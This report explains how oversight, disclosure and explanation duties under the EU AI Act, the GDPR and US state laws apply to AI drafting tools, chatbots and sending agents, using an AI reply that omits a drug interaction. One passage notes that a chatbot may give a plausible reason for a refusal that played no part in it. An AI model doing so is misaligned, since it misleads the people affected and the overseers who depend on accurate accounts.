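# How human oversight and explainability requirements are applied to AI-assisted communication

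## What AI-assisted communication is and what the principles ask of it

AI-assisted communication is the use of an AI system to draft, rewrite, answer or send messages between people, or between an organisation and people. The early forms were spelling correction and, later, the short ready-made replies that Gmail offered under an email. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it, have extended AI assistance to whole letters to patients, customer service conversations, and emails that software sends while its user is doing something else.

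*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), published before most of these products existed, defines its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for a communicator "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". This definition excludes bots that represent no other person, such as Siri. A company's chatbot is a borderline case because it answers for an organisation, but ethical codes on AI still cover it, and the broader term "AI-assisted communication" includes it. The paper classifies systems along several dimensions, of which autonomy matters most for oversight. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can work on messages without the sender's supervision, and everyday products fall into three arrangements along this dimension.

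A drafting assistant proposes text that a person can edit, reject or send. Several large American health systems use one to help answer messages from patients. The patient writes through an online portal, a draft reply appears under the message, and the clinician starts from either the draft or a blank page (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). These assistants are attractive because message volume rose by 157% during the Covid-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and clinicians often answer after hours.

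A chatbot exchanges messages directly with the recipient, without a person sending each reply. For example, when a customer reports on a parcel company's help page that a box arrived crushed, the chatbot replies with the claims procedure and deadline.

A sending agent writes and sends messages for a user as part of a longer task. OpenAI's "dots", launched in September 2026, run around the clock across the apps a user connects. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an anecdote from the launch text in which a dot found that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The anecdote is marketing, but it gives a fair picture of the arrangement.

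Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. In this report, the reviewer checks a draft or approves an action before it takes effect, and the recipient gets the message.

| | Drafting assistant: reply to a patient | Chatbot: crushed parcel | Sending agent: forgotten invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm that sells the drafting tool | The firm that sells the chatbot | OpenAI |
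| Deployer | The clinic | The parcel company | The tester, who uses it for work |
| Reviewer | The doctor or nurse who answers | Nobody, before the reply goes out | The tester, when the agent requests approval |
| Recipient | The patient | The customer | The publication |

The entries in the agent column can vary, because an agent's settings determine whether there is a reviewer. The Work agent from the French company Mistral stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users defining what a dot may do on its own, with a separate check before it acts. The same agent may therefore have a human reviewer for an invoice but none for the reminder a week later. There may also be no deployer under the AI Act,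 which excludes purely personal, non-professional use, as In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* points out. A person whose agent sends birthday greetings therefore has no oversight duty under the Act.

### Four principles in three texts

Most of the vocabulary comes from three documents. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission set up, contains seven requirements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) six weeks later, and ministers revised it in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. None of the three is legally binding, but governments have committed themselves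 to the OECD and UNESCO texts, and EU legislators cited the expert group's work in the AI Act's preamble.

The expert group named three approaches to **human oversight**. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in every case, like the doctor who reads each draft. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it, as a supervisor might watch the day's chatbot conversations. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all, like a medical director who keeps the drafting tool away from cancer results. The OECD lists "capacity for human agency and oversight" among its safeguards, and the 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. UNESCO connects oversight to responsibility, which must always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity, and says an AI system cannot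 take over ultimate responsibility.

An organisation could satisfy all of that and still not know whether its oversight works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, proposes a more demanding definition. Under this definition, oversight is a deliberate activity in which named people monitor the system and intervene, and it succeeds to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act. Giving someone the responsibility without the means creates only an illusion of control. Human oversight therefore means arrangements that let a person notice a system's errors and prevent or correct their effects.

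**Transparency**, for messages, largely means knowing that AI is involved. The expert group wrote that people need to be aware that they are *interacting* with an AI system, and the OECD also refers to "interactions". The parcel customer is clearly interacting with one. The patient may not be, since she is arguably interacting with her doctor, who started from an AI draft. UNESCO's wording covers her case more easily because it includes services that people deliver with AI assistance. Both the expert group and the OECD add a duty to inform people about what a system can and cannot do, which is more useful to the doctor than to the patient.

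The expert group treats **explainability** as part of transparency and wants explanations that suit the person receiving them. The OECD says those affected should get plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic that *led to* a prediction, a decision or a piece of content, but only "where feasible and useful". Reporting what *led to* an output is a high bar for language models, because a chatbot asked why it refused a claim can give a plausible reason that had no part in the refusal. Only a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually produced the output, meets the OECD's wording. UNESCO makes the duty depend on the stakes and says a meaningful explanation should come with any decision whose effects are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise more than low-risk.

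**Accountability** is the last principle in the OECD's list and depends on the others. AI actors are accountable, according to their roles, for whether their systems work properly. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that people can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. The expert group adds auditability and accessible redress, and UNESCO adds protection for whistle-blowers.

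### Duties to the reviewer and duties to the recipient

The three texts mostly refer to "stakeholders" or "users" in general, which obscures the difference between the person who checks an AI-assisted message and the person who reads it. This difference matters in practice because each principle creates separate duties towards the two.

| Principle | Towards the reviewer | Towards the recipient |
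|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Time, competence and authority to change, reject or stop a message | Protection from errors, and a way to reach a person |
| Transparency | Notice that the text is an AI draft, and of the tool's known weaknesses | Disclosure: notice, in a form they can perceive, that AI played a part |
| Explainability | The records or sources behind the draft | Plain reasons, sufficient to challenge the outcome |
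| Accountability | A defined share of responsibility, and a log of the draft and the edits | An identifiable body that answers for the message, and redress |

An organisation can meet its duties to the people who review AI drafts while neglecting the people who receive them, or the reverse. A clinic might show its doctors exactly which lab result a draft relied on but tell patients nothing. Another might put "written with AI assistance" under every reply, which informs the patient but doesn't help the doctor catch a wrong dose. The duties can also conflict. A deployer may argue that careful review makes disclosure unnecessary because the doctor has adopted the text as her own, but the strength of that argument depends on how well she reviewed it.

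### One reply along the chain

Operationalising a principle means turning it into something people can build, follow and check. A *principle* states a value. A *requirement* states what must be true of a particular system, precisely enough that someone could check whether the system meets it. A *control* is the product feature or working step meant to meet the requirement, and *evidence* is whatever lets an outsider judge whether the control works. The expert group began this work in July 2020 with ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Such a checklist can help an organisation find its requirements, but it cannot provide independent evidence because the organisation is assessing itself.

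Suppose a patient asks through the portal whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her record shows that she takes a blood thinner, and the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The tool drafts a friendly reply that she can take ibuprofen with food for up to a week and should call if the knee swells, but the draft doesn't mention the blood thinner.

To apply the principle of human oversight, a clinic could require that no draft that mentions a medicine goes out until a clinician has compared it with the patient's current medication list. This calls for substantive review, meaning that someone competent to judge the text examines what it says, including its facts. "A clinician shall review all drafts" would be a poor requirement because a two-second glance satisfies it. As a control, the software could display the medication list beside the draft, let the clinician edit the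 text, and make a "start blank" button as prominent as "use draft".

Most of the difficulty is in showing that doctors' review works. The easiest evidence to produce is a log with a doctor's name next to every reply, but this proves only that doctors pressed "send", and it would look the same if they had read nothing. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, wrote that adding a human to automated decision-making does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system does. Better evidence would come from inserting drafts with known errors into a test version of the inbox and calculating the miss rate, the share of those drafts whose error the reviewer fails to correct. Alternatively, a second clinician could check a sample of sent replies against the records.

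Transparency also leads from a principle to a requirement, a control and evidence, but it concerns a different person, the patient. The requirement might be that patients learn of the AI's role in a reply before they rely on it. The control might be a line at the top of the message, and the evidence might be a test of whether patients notice and understand that line.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

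The outcome in the ibuprofen case depends entirely on the doctor's reading, which is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power have studied related problems of supervising machines for decades, and the EU's AI Act makes awareness of automation bias an element of human oversight.

Automated errors are probably harder to catch in prose. A pilot can check a warning light against an instrument, but a draft reply may contain fifteen statements, one of which is wrong and looks just like the rest. Readers also treat style as a sign of care, so they look twice at a clumsy or hurried sentence. Hancock and colleagues raised the possibility that such cues would lose their value for recipients once software shapes the text. Reviewers have the same problem, because sound and dangerous drafts are equally polished.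 AI drafts are often longer, too. In one comparison of replies to 50 messages with negative sentiment, summarised by Hu and colleagues, the AI replies were about three times as long as the clinicians'.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to notice. The doctor can read the draft, agree with every sentence, and still miss that it leaves out the blood thinner. To catch the omission, she has to work out for herself what a complete answer would contain and compare the draft with it, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save her.

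Early drafts contained faults of both kinds. In an ophthalmology study in the same review, inappropriate answers mostly involved bad recommendations and incorrect or missing information. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools. Better tools may not make the reviewer's task easier, though, because doctors have less reason to keep looking for errors if they rarely find any. Physicians' miss rates in experiments therefore deserve attention separately from the quality of the drafts.

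### What each kind of evidence can establish

Legal texts establish what the clinic must do and who is responsible if it doesn't. They don't describe what happens in practice, such as when a doctor is working at a screen at nine in the evening. Design theory, such as the framework by Gaube and colleagues, gives reasons to expect that one control will work better than another, but those expectations still need testing.

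Researchers do this testing in controlled experiments. When they plant the errors, they know the right answers, so they can calculate a miss rate and compare two designs fairly. But participants usually know they are in a study and have no real patients waiting. Results are also hard to pool. Hu and colleagues found that the 23 studies in their review varied greatly in design and rigour, and that some were simulations while others took place inside live record systems.

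Usage records from real work provide editing times, reading times and the utilisation rate (the share of AI drafts that people use as the starting point of their message). A high rate could mean that the drafts are good or that doctors don't question them, and the records seldom contain the correct answer needed to tell which.

Audits and surveys cover many organisations. An auditor can check whether a chatbot displays a notice or whether a company has a written review procedure, but a written procedure is weak evidence that staff follow it. Survey respondents also have reasons to describe themselves as compliant. Complaints, failures and court rulings give the most detail on how a particular control broke down and who was harmed. Because these cases come to light when something goes wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often the same control works.

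## What laws and official guidance require when AI writes or sends a message

In the EU, the duty to tell people about AI in their messages comes mainly from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike most of the Act's requirements, Article 50 applies regardless of a system's risk class, so it covers ordinary email tools and customer service chatbots. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI (paragraph 1), and must mark AI output so that software can detect it (paragraph 2). Deployers must label deepfakes and some published texts (paragraph 4). Paragraph 3 covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation and rarely matters for written messages.

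The article is short, and most of the practical answers come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). On 20 July, the Commission approved the content of a draft but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready (European Commission, 2026, covering communication). Adoption appears to have followed. The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, but gives no separate adoption date. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how regulators are likely to read it.

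Those regulators are mostly national market surveillance authorities, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### When a drafted reply needs no notice

Article 50(1) covers only systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The European Commission reads this as a two-way exchange in which the system itself communicates with the person. One question and one reply are enough, and email counts. If a doctor uses a drafting assistant to write the clinic's emailed reply to the patient who asked about ibuprofen, the patient is dealing with the doctor and needs no notice under this paragraph. The Commission's guidelines give the parallel example of customer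 service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate.

Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid the disclosure duty by seating an employee in front of a chatbot and calling every conversation human, since the mere possibility that a person might step in does not remove the duty. Where a service mixes AI replies with human ones, each AI reply needs disclosure unless it has been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". The last condition means that the recipient must be dealing mainly with the person who sends the reply. If a supervisor watches a hundred chatbot conversations and occasionally intervenes, the replies that go out untouched still need disclosure.

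The meaning of "properly" is unclear for private messages, because the guidelines define human review in detail only for published texts. It would be natural to apply the same definition to private messages, which would require the doctor to check the facts in the draft. A company could argue that the Commission wrote that standard for newspapers and public bodies, and that an email needs less review. Until an authority or a court decides, it will remain unclear how brief a review can be and still count as proper.

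The doctor also interacts with an AI system, and the provider must inform her of this unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and says there should be "almost no doubt left" that the person is dealing with AI. Its examples of obvious cases include tools that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatment. A helpdesk chatbot for the public doesn't qualify, because customers may mistake its replies for a person's even if they know that chatbots exist.

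### What a sending agent must reveal

An agent that manages correspondence, makes bookings or negotiates falls under Article 50(1) if it can interact with people while doing so. Under the guidelines, it must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts. If OpenAI's dot emails a publication about a forgotten invoice, the email would need something like "Sent by an AI agent for" and the user's name. The European Commission accepts an AI label at the top of an email as one form of notice. It also mentions electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, that an agent could use to prove its identity and its authority to act.

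Because providers can't foresee everyone an agent will write to, the guidelines say that they should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that it identifies itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it requests authorisation or reports back. The rule covers a chain of agents that ends with a person, but not traffic between two agents that no person sees.

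The duty to name the user has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives the duty to name the user from the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable. This reasoning is sensible, since a publication that receives an invoice from software has to know who is responsible for it, but a court could find that it goes beyond the article's text.

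These notices are required even when someone uses AI for purely personal purposes, because the Act's exclusion for such use doesn't remove the provider's duties. An agent that sends birthday greetings, for example, must still identify itself as AI.

It is less clear whether disclosure is required when the user reads the agent's message and clicks "approve", and the agent then sends it. The click could count as sending the message, because a doctor who clicks "send" also only sets software in motion. But if the agent will also read the reply and write the next message, it is hard to call the user the main interlocutor, and disclosure seems the safer reading.

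### Notices that are not enough

The notice has to reach the recipient at the latest when the interaction begins, and it has to be clear and easy to tell apart from its surroundings. The European Commission lists several kinds of disclosure that are insufficient on their own:

- a clause in the terms and conditions, a URL or the product documentation
- a machine-readable mark that the recipient cannot perceive
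- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like persona that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"

A parcel company would fail this test if its chatbot appeared as "Emma, your assistant" beside a photo of a woman, even if the company's terms of use mentioned AI. A banner above the first reply that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" would normally pass, because one prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases.

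Riskier contexts probably need reminders during the conversation. The Commission's examples include complaints handling, health advice, and systems that deal with children, elderly people or people in distress. The parcel chatbot handles complaints, so its banner may need to stay visible or reappear. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a person asks, or when the exchange suggests that the person is confused. The Commission also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a notice they see everywhere, and it leaves providers to decide how to balance these aims.

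### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. This duty applies to what the system produces, so the provider of the drafting tool must mark the ibuprofen draft even if the doctor checks every word.

The main exception is for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter what the user put in. According to the European Commission, spelling and grammar correction, light stylistic polishing and translation need no mark, but summaries and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning do. If the doctor writes her own reply and the tool fixes the commas, the result is exempt. If she types "no, she's on a blood thinner" and the tool turns this into three friendly paragraphs, the tool has generated new content. Some messages from the same product may therefore need a mark while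 others don't.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can mark AI-generated content. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Providers that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions from the authorities.

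For text in a file format that can carry metadata, the code calls for both a digitally signed record in the metadata and an invisible watermark in the content. Plain text carries no metadata, so a watermark alone is sufficient. A text watermark is typically a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a matching detector can find if the text is long enough. The code exempts very short text and appears to set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It acknowledges that a watermark may be less reliable in ordinary text above that length than in very long text. Many replies to patients are shorter than 150 words and may carry no mark.

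Providers must supply a free detection tool, though smaller providers may charge for heavy use. For watermarks in plain text, they may limit access to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and authorities, because the results could mislead lay users. A patient may therefore be unable to check whether software wrote her doctor's reply. Machine-readable marking is more useful to platforms and investigators than to the person who opens an email, which is one reason the Commission does not count it as disclosure.

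The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That grace period covered only marking, so from August even older chatbots had to tell people that they were AI.

### Published text and what counts as review

Article 50(4) is the part of the Act that expressly allows human review to replace disclosure. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The ibuprofen reply is private correspondence, so Article 50(4) does not cover it. It would cover a page on the clinic's website about painkillers and blood thinners, because public health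 is a matter of public interest and anyone can read the page.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately review the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, which requires a responsible editor who is actually able to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. A spell-check, an automated check, a cursory approval or an editorial policy that isn't applied in practice doesn't count. For example, AI articles need a label if a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human then corrects only the grammar.

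A person or organisation must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find the contact details easily.

Substantive AI changes made after sign-off void the exception, which depends on a competent person having examined the words the public reads. Suppose a pharmacist approves a clinic's web page, and the communications team then uses an AI tool to shorten it for social media. The tool drops the sentence about blood thinners. The pharmacist approved only the longer text, so nobody has examined the version patients see. The clinic must have the new version reviewed or label it. A grammar correction after approval should not void the exception, because it isn't a substantive change.

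The code demands less proof of human review than the guidelines demand of the review itself. In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories outside the regulated media to name the person with editorial responsibility and to describe the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. They expressly do not ask for a record of each review. An inspector can therefore see that a clinic has a pharmacist and a review procedure, but may find no evidence that the pharmacist read a given page. This makes the rule lighter for small organisations but harder to enforce.

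### Oversight and explanation for high-risk systems

The AI Act's full oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

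It is unclear what a provider has to do to keep someone "aware". A line of warning text might meet the requirement but have no effect on a tired reviewer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the clinic, context would include how many messages a doctor must answer per hour, which the software provider doesn't control.

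Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions for the people who run and check it, covering its accuracy, its limits and the oversight measures it needs.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right still applies if someone reviewed the output, because the decision only has to be based on the output and need not be fully automated.

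Most writing assistants are not high-risk under the Act, which classifies systems by their purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, including many medical devices. A general email tool falls under neither. The clinic's tool is harder to classify, because software that recommends treatment can count as a medical device, and "you can take ibuprofen with food" is close to a recommendation. A provider that markets its tool for correspondence will argue that the doctor gives the advice.

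A message can also come from a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses whether someone qualifies for a benefit and then drafts the refusal letter. If an official has already made the decision and the AI only drafts the letter, the system probably isn't high-risk. The EU AI Act exempts systems in its listed high-risk areas if they only perform narrow procedural tasks or improve work a person has already completed, unless they profile people. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, warns that these exemptions let operators argue that their systems are not high-risk, and that affected people then lose the right to an explanation under Article 86.

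These duties mostly do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*; artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for years before Article 14 applies to it.

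The text that Eduverse reproduces postpones only the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that decides which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

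Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them, whether or not the system is on the high-risk list. This right applies mainly to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. Showing how different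 data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" call for an explanation that gives the real grounds for a decision, including when AI writes the letter. If a scoring system rejects an application and a language model then writes the email to the applicant, the company would have to give the model those grounds and check that the email states them accurately.

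Human involvement can also remove the GDPR right, because a decision that an official truly makes is no longer based solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities accept this only where the involvement is more than token and the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person merely forward the result therefore doesn't necessarily take a case outside the rule.

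Neither law entitles the patient with the sore knee to an explanation, because the reply about ibuprofen gives advice and does not decide anything about her rights or her access to care. She can ask the doctor, but the doctor may not know why the software left out the blood thinner.

### Clinical messages in California, and two other state laws

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt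 because they contain no clinical information.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The law specifies the reviewer's qualification, whereas the EU guidelines refer only to "relevant knowledge". But it doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. A nurse who reads the draft once between two phone calls appears to satisfy the exemption as fully as one who checks the medication list. Enforcement relies on existing licensing powers over facilities and clinics and on the state medical boards' jurisdiction over doctors.

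California's legislators added the exemption for human-reviewed messages by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The same document also describes a requirement that reviewed messages still carry a disclaimer saying that AI generated the text and a human reviewed it. This requirement is probably left over from an earlier version of the bill, and the final law doesn't contain it. Legislators thus had the option of requiring disclosure even after human review, but they chose to let review replace disclosure.

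Utah reaches a similar result through its definition of generative AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024 and amended in 2025, requires people in licensed occupations to disclose generative AI in certain high-risk interactions, including medical advice. The Act defines generative AI as a system that produces output with limited or no human oversight, so a closely supervised drafting assistant arguably doesn't qualify.

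Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has required healthcare providers to disclose AI used in a service or treatment, normally by the day the service begins. The requirement has no exemption for AI output that a person has reviewed. However, the notice it prescribes tells patients that they are *interacting* with an AI system, so it is unclear how the requirement applies to an AI-drafted email that a doctor has checked and sent.

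### One email in three arrangements

The requirements for the ibuprofen email depend on who handles the draft. The table assumes a private email to one patient and shows the EU and California rules side by side, although a single clinic is unlikely to face all of them.

| Rule | Doctor checks the facts and sends | Receptionist skims and sends | Software sends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), notice of AI | No notice | Uncertain: the review may not be "proper" | Notice required, with the clinic's name if an agent sends it |
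| Article 50(2), machine-readable mark | Provider must mark the draft unless it is very short | Same | Same |
| Article 50(4), label on published text | Does not apply to private email | Same | Same |
| Articles 13 and 14, information and oversight | Only if the tool is high-risk, and not before December 2027 | Same | Same |
| Article 86 and GDPR, explanation | No right, because the email contains advice and no decision | Same | Same |
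| AB 3030, clinical disclaimer | No disclaimer | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Disclaimer and contact instructions |

California's precision is useful in the receptionist's case. She has no clinical licence, so the clinic must add the disclaimer, and nobody has to judge how carefully she read the message. Under the EU guidelines, the outcome depends on how well she reviewed it, which is more relevant but much harder for an inspector to determine.

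The doctor's case is more troubling. If the doctor overlooks the missing blood thinner, the patient receives dangerous advice in the doctor's name, in an email that looks the same as a sound one. No rule in the table gives the patient a reason to be suspicious, though the patient may later receive compensation under negligence law.

### Should review replace disclosure?

Article 50(4) and AB 3030 explicitly waive the AI notice when a person has reviewed the text, and the guidelines on Article 50(1) do the same for private messages. One argument for this is that a doctor who checks a draft and sends it in her own name is responsible for it, just as she would be for a letter that an assistant prepared or a template she adapted. Patients have never received a notice about those. On this view, what matters to the patient is that a competent person takes responsibility for the advice.

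Exempting reviewed messages from the disclaimer also gives organisations a reason to pay for review. A clinic that wants to avoid disclaimers has to have qualified staff check the drafts. A checked email without a label is safer than an unchecked one with a label, because the label doesn't correct a wrong dose. And if every email written with a little AI help carried a notice, patients might soon ignore the notices on messages that no human had seen.

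However, the exemption removes the patient's warning on the assumption that the review worked. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, so some drafts will pass with their errors intact, and a warning would have been most useful on those drafts. The exemption can also discourage careful review, because a quick click takes less effort and, where nobody records or tests the review, removes the warning just as effectively. The Commission's exclusion of cursory approval is meant to prevent this for published text, but AB 3030 has no equivalent wording.

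Disclosure also has purposes that review cannot serve. The lawmaker behind AB 3030 argued, in a fact sheet quoted by the Medical Board of California, that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with" and that trust in a doctor can take months to build. That concern applies to reviewed drafts too. A patient who reads three warm paragraphs may think her doctor spent time on her case, when the doctor spent ten seconds. She might want to know that AI drafted the message, even if every fact in it is right.

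Disclosure and human review can be used together. A short notice could tell the patient that AI drafted the message and a named doctor checked it. California requires disclosure on AI-written police reports even though an officer reviews and signs them. Such a notice could do harm, however, if it made patients distrust correct advice.

Whether patients benefit from having human review replace an AI notice depends largely on how often reviewers miss errors. If doctors catch nearly all of them, the patient loses little by not being told that AI was used. If they miss a substantial share, she gives up the notice in return for a check that may not have happened, and she has no way to find out whether it did. Lawmakers could keep the exemption and reduce that risk by granting it only to organisations that test their reviewers with planted errors or have a second clinician check a sample of the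 replies they send. Neither AB 3030 nor the EU code requires either measure.

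## How a principle becomes a testable product requirement

Article 14 of the AI Act gives limited help to a clinic that wants its doctors to catch errors in AI drafts, because it lists a concrete item such as a stop button alongside vague ones such as understanding the system's limits. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues call this a loose collection and offer a theory that could help organize it. They say the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that.

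They set four conditions for effective human oversight. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. She needs *self-control*, so that she can decide on an action and carry it through. She also needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. All four are matters of degree, and a person counts as effective when she has enough of them for the setting she works in.

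On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. A doctor who could not have known about the blood thinner would not be morally responsible for missing it, even if her name is beside the reply in the log. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can follow different rules. Their theory rests on conceptual analysis, so product features based on it still need testing.

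### Features for each condition

For the doctor to have causal power, the assistant must first send no message until she acts. Her options to change or reject the draft must also work in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An assistant that sent every draft after ten minutes unless the doctor objected would come close to offering a pseudo-option, because on a busy morning she would not have opened most of the drafts in time.

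Organisations sometimes take away a choice that their software offers. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had the authority to override the result. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A clinic should therefore state in writing that doctors may reject any draft, and it should not require a justification for rejecting a draft if it requires none for accepting one. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a wrong output stand if they can't easily explain their doubts.

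For epistemic access, the reviewer needs to see the source record beside the draft. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input, and in the ibuprofen case the problem is visible only in the input. Gaube and colleagues split the task into three parts: the information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. If the screen shows fourteen medicines in small type, the information is available, but a tired doctor may not notice the blood thinner. The software could highlight the blood thinner whenever a draft mentions ibuprofen. A receptionist might notice the highlight and still not know why it matters, so the requirement has to specify a qualified reviewer as well as a display. Experiments would have to test whether an explanation of the draft would also help the reviewer.

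If an agent sends messages for a user, the approval screen should show the full text, the recipient and any attachments, because a prompt like "Send the invoice?" gives the user almost nothing to check.

The order in which a reviewer sees things also matters, because after reading a draft she tends to notice whatever agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues mention designs that make people think about a case first, or that show the system's output only after they have formed a view, though users like such designs less. Using such a design for every message would remove most of the tool's benefit. A clinic could reserve it for questions about medicines and ask the doctor to choose "yes", "no" or "need more information" before the draft appears.

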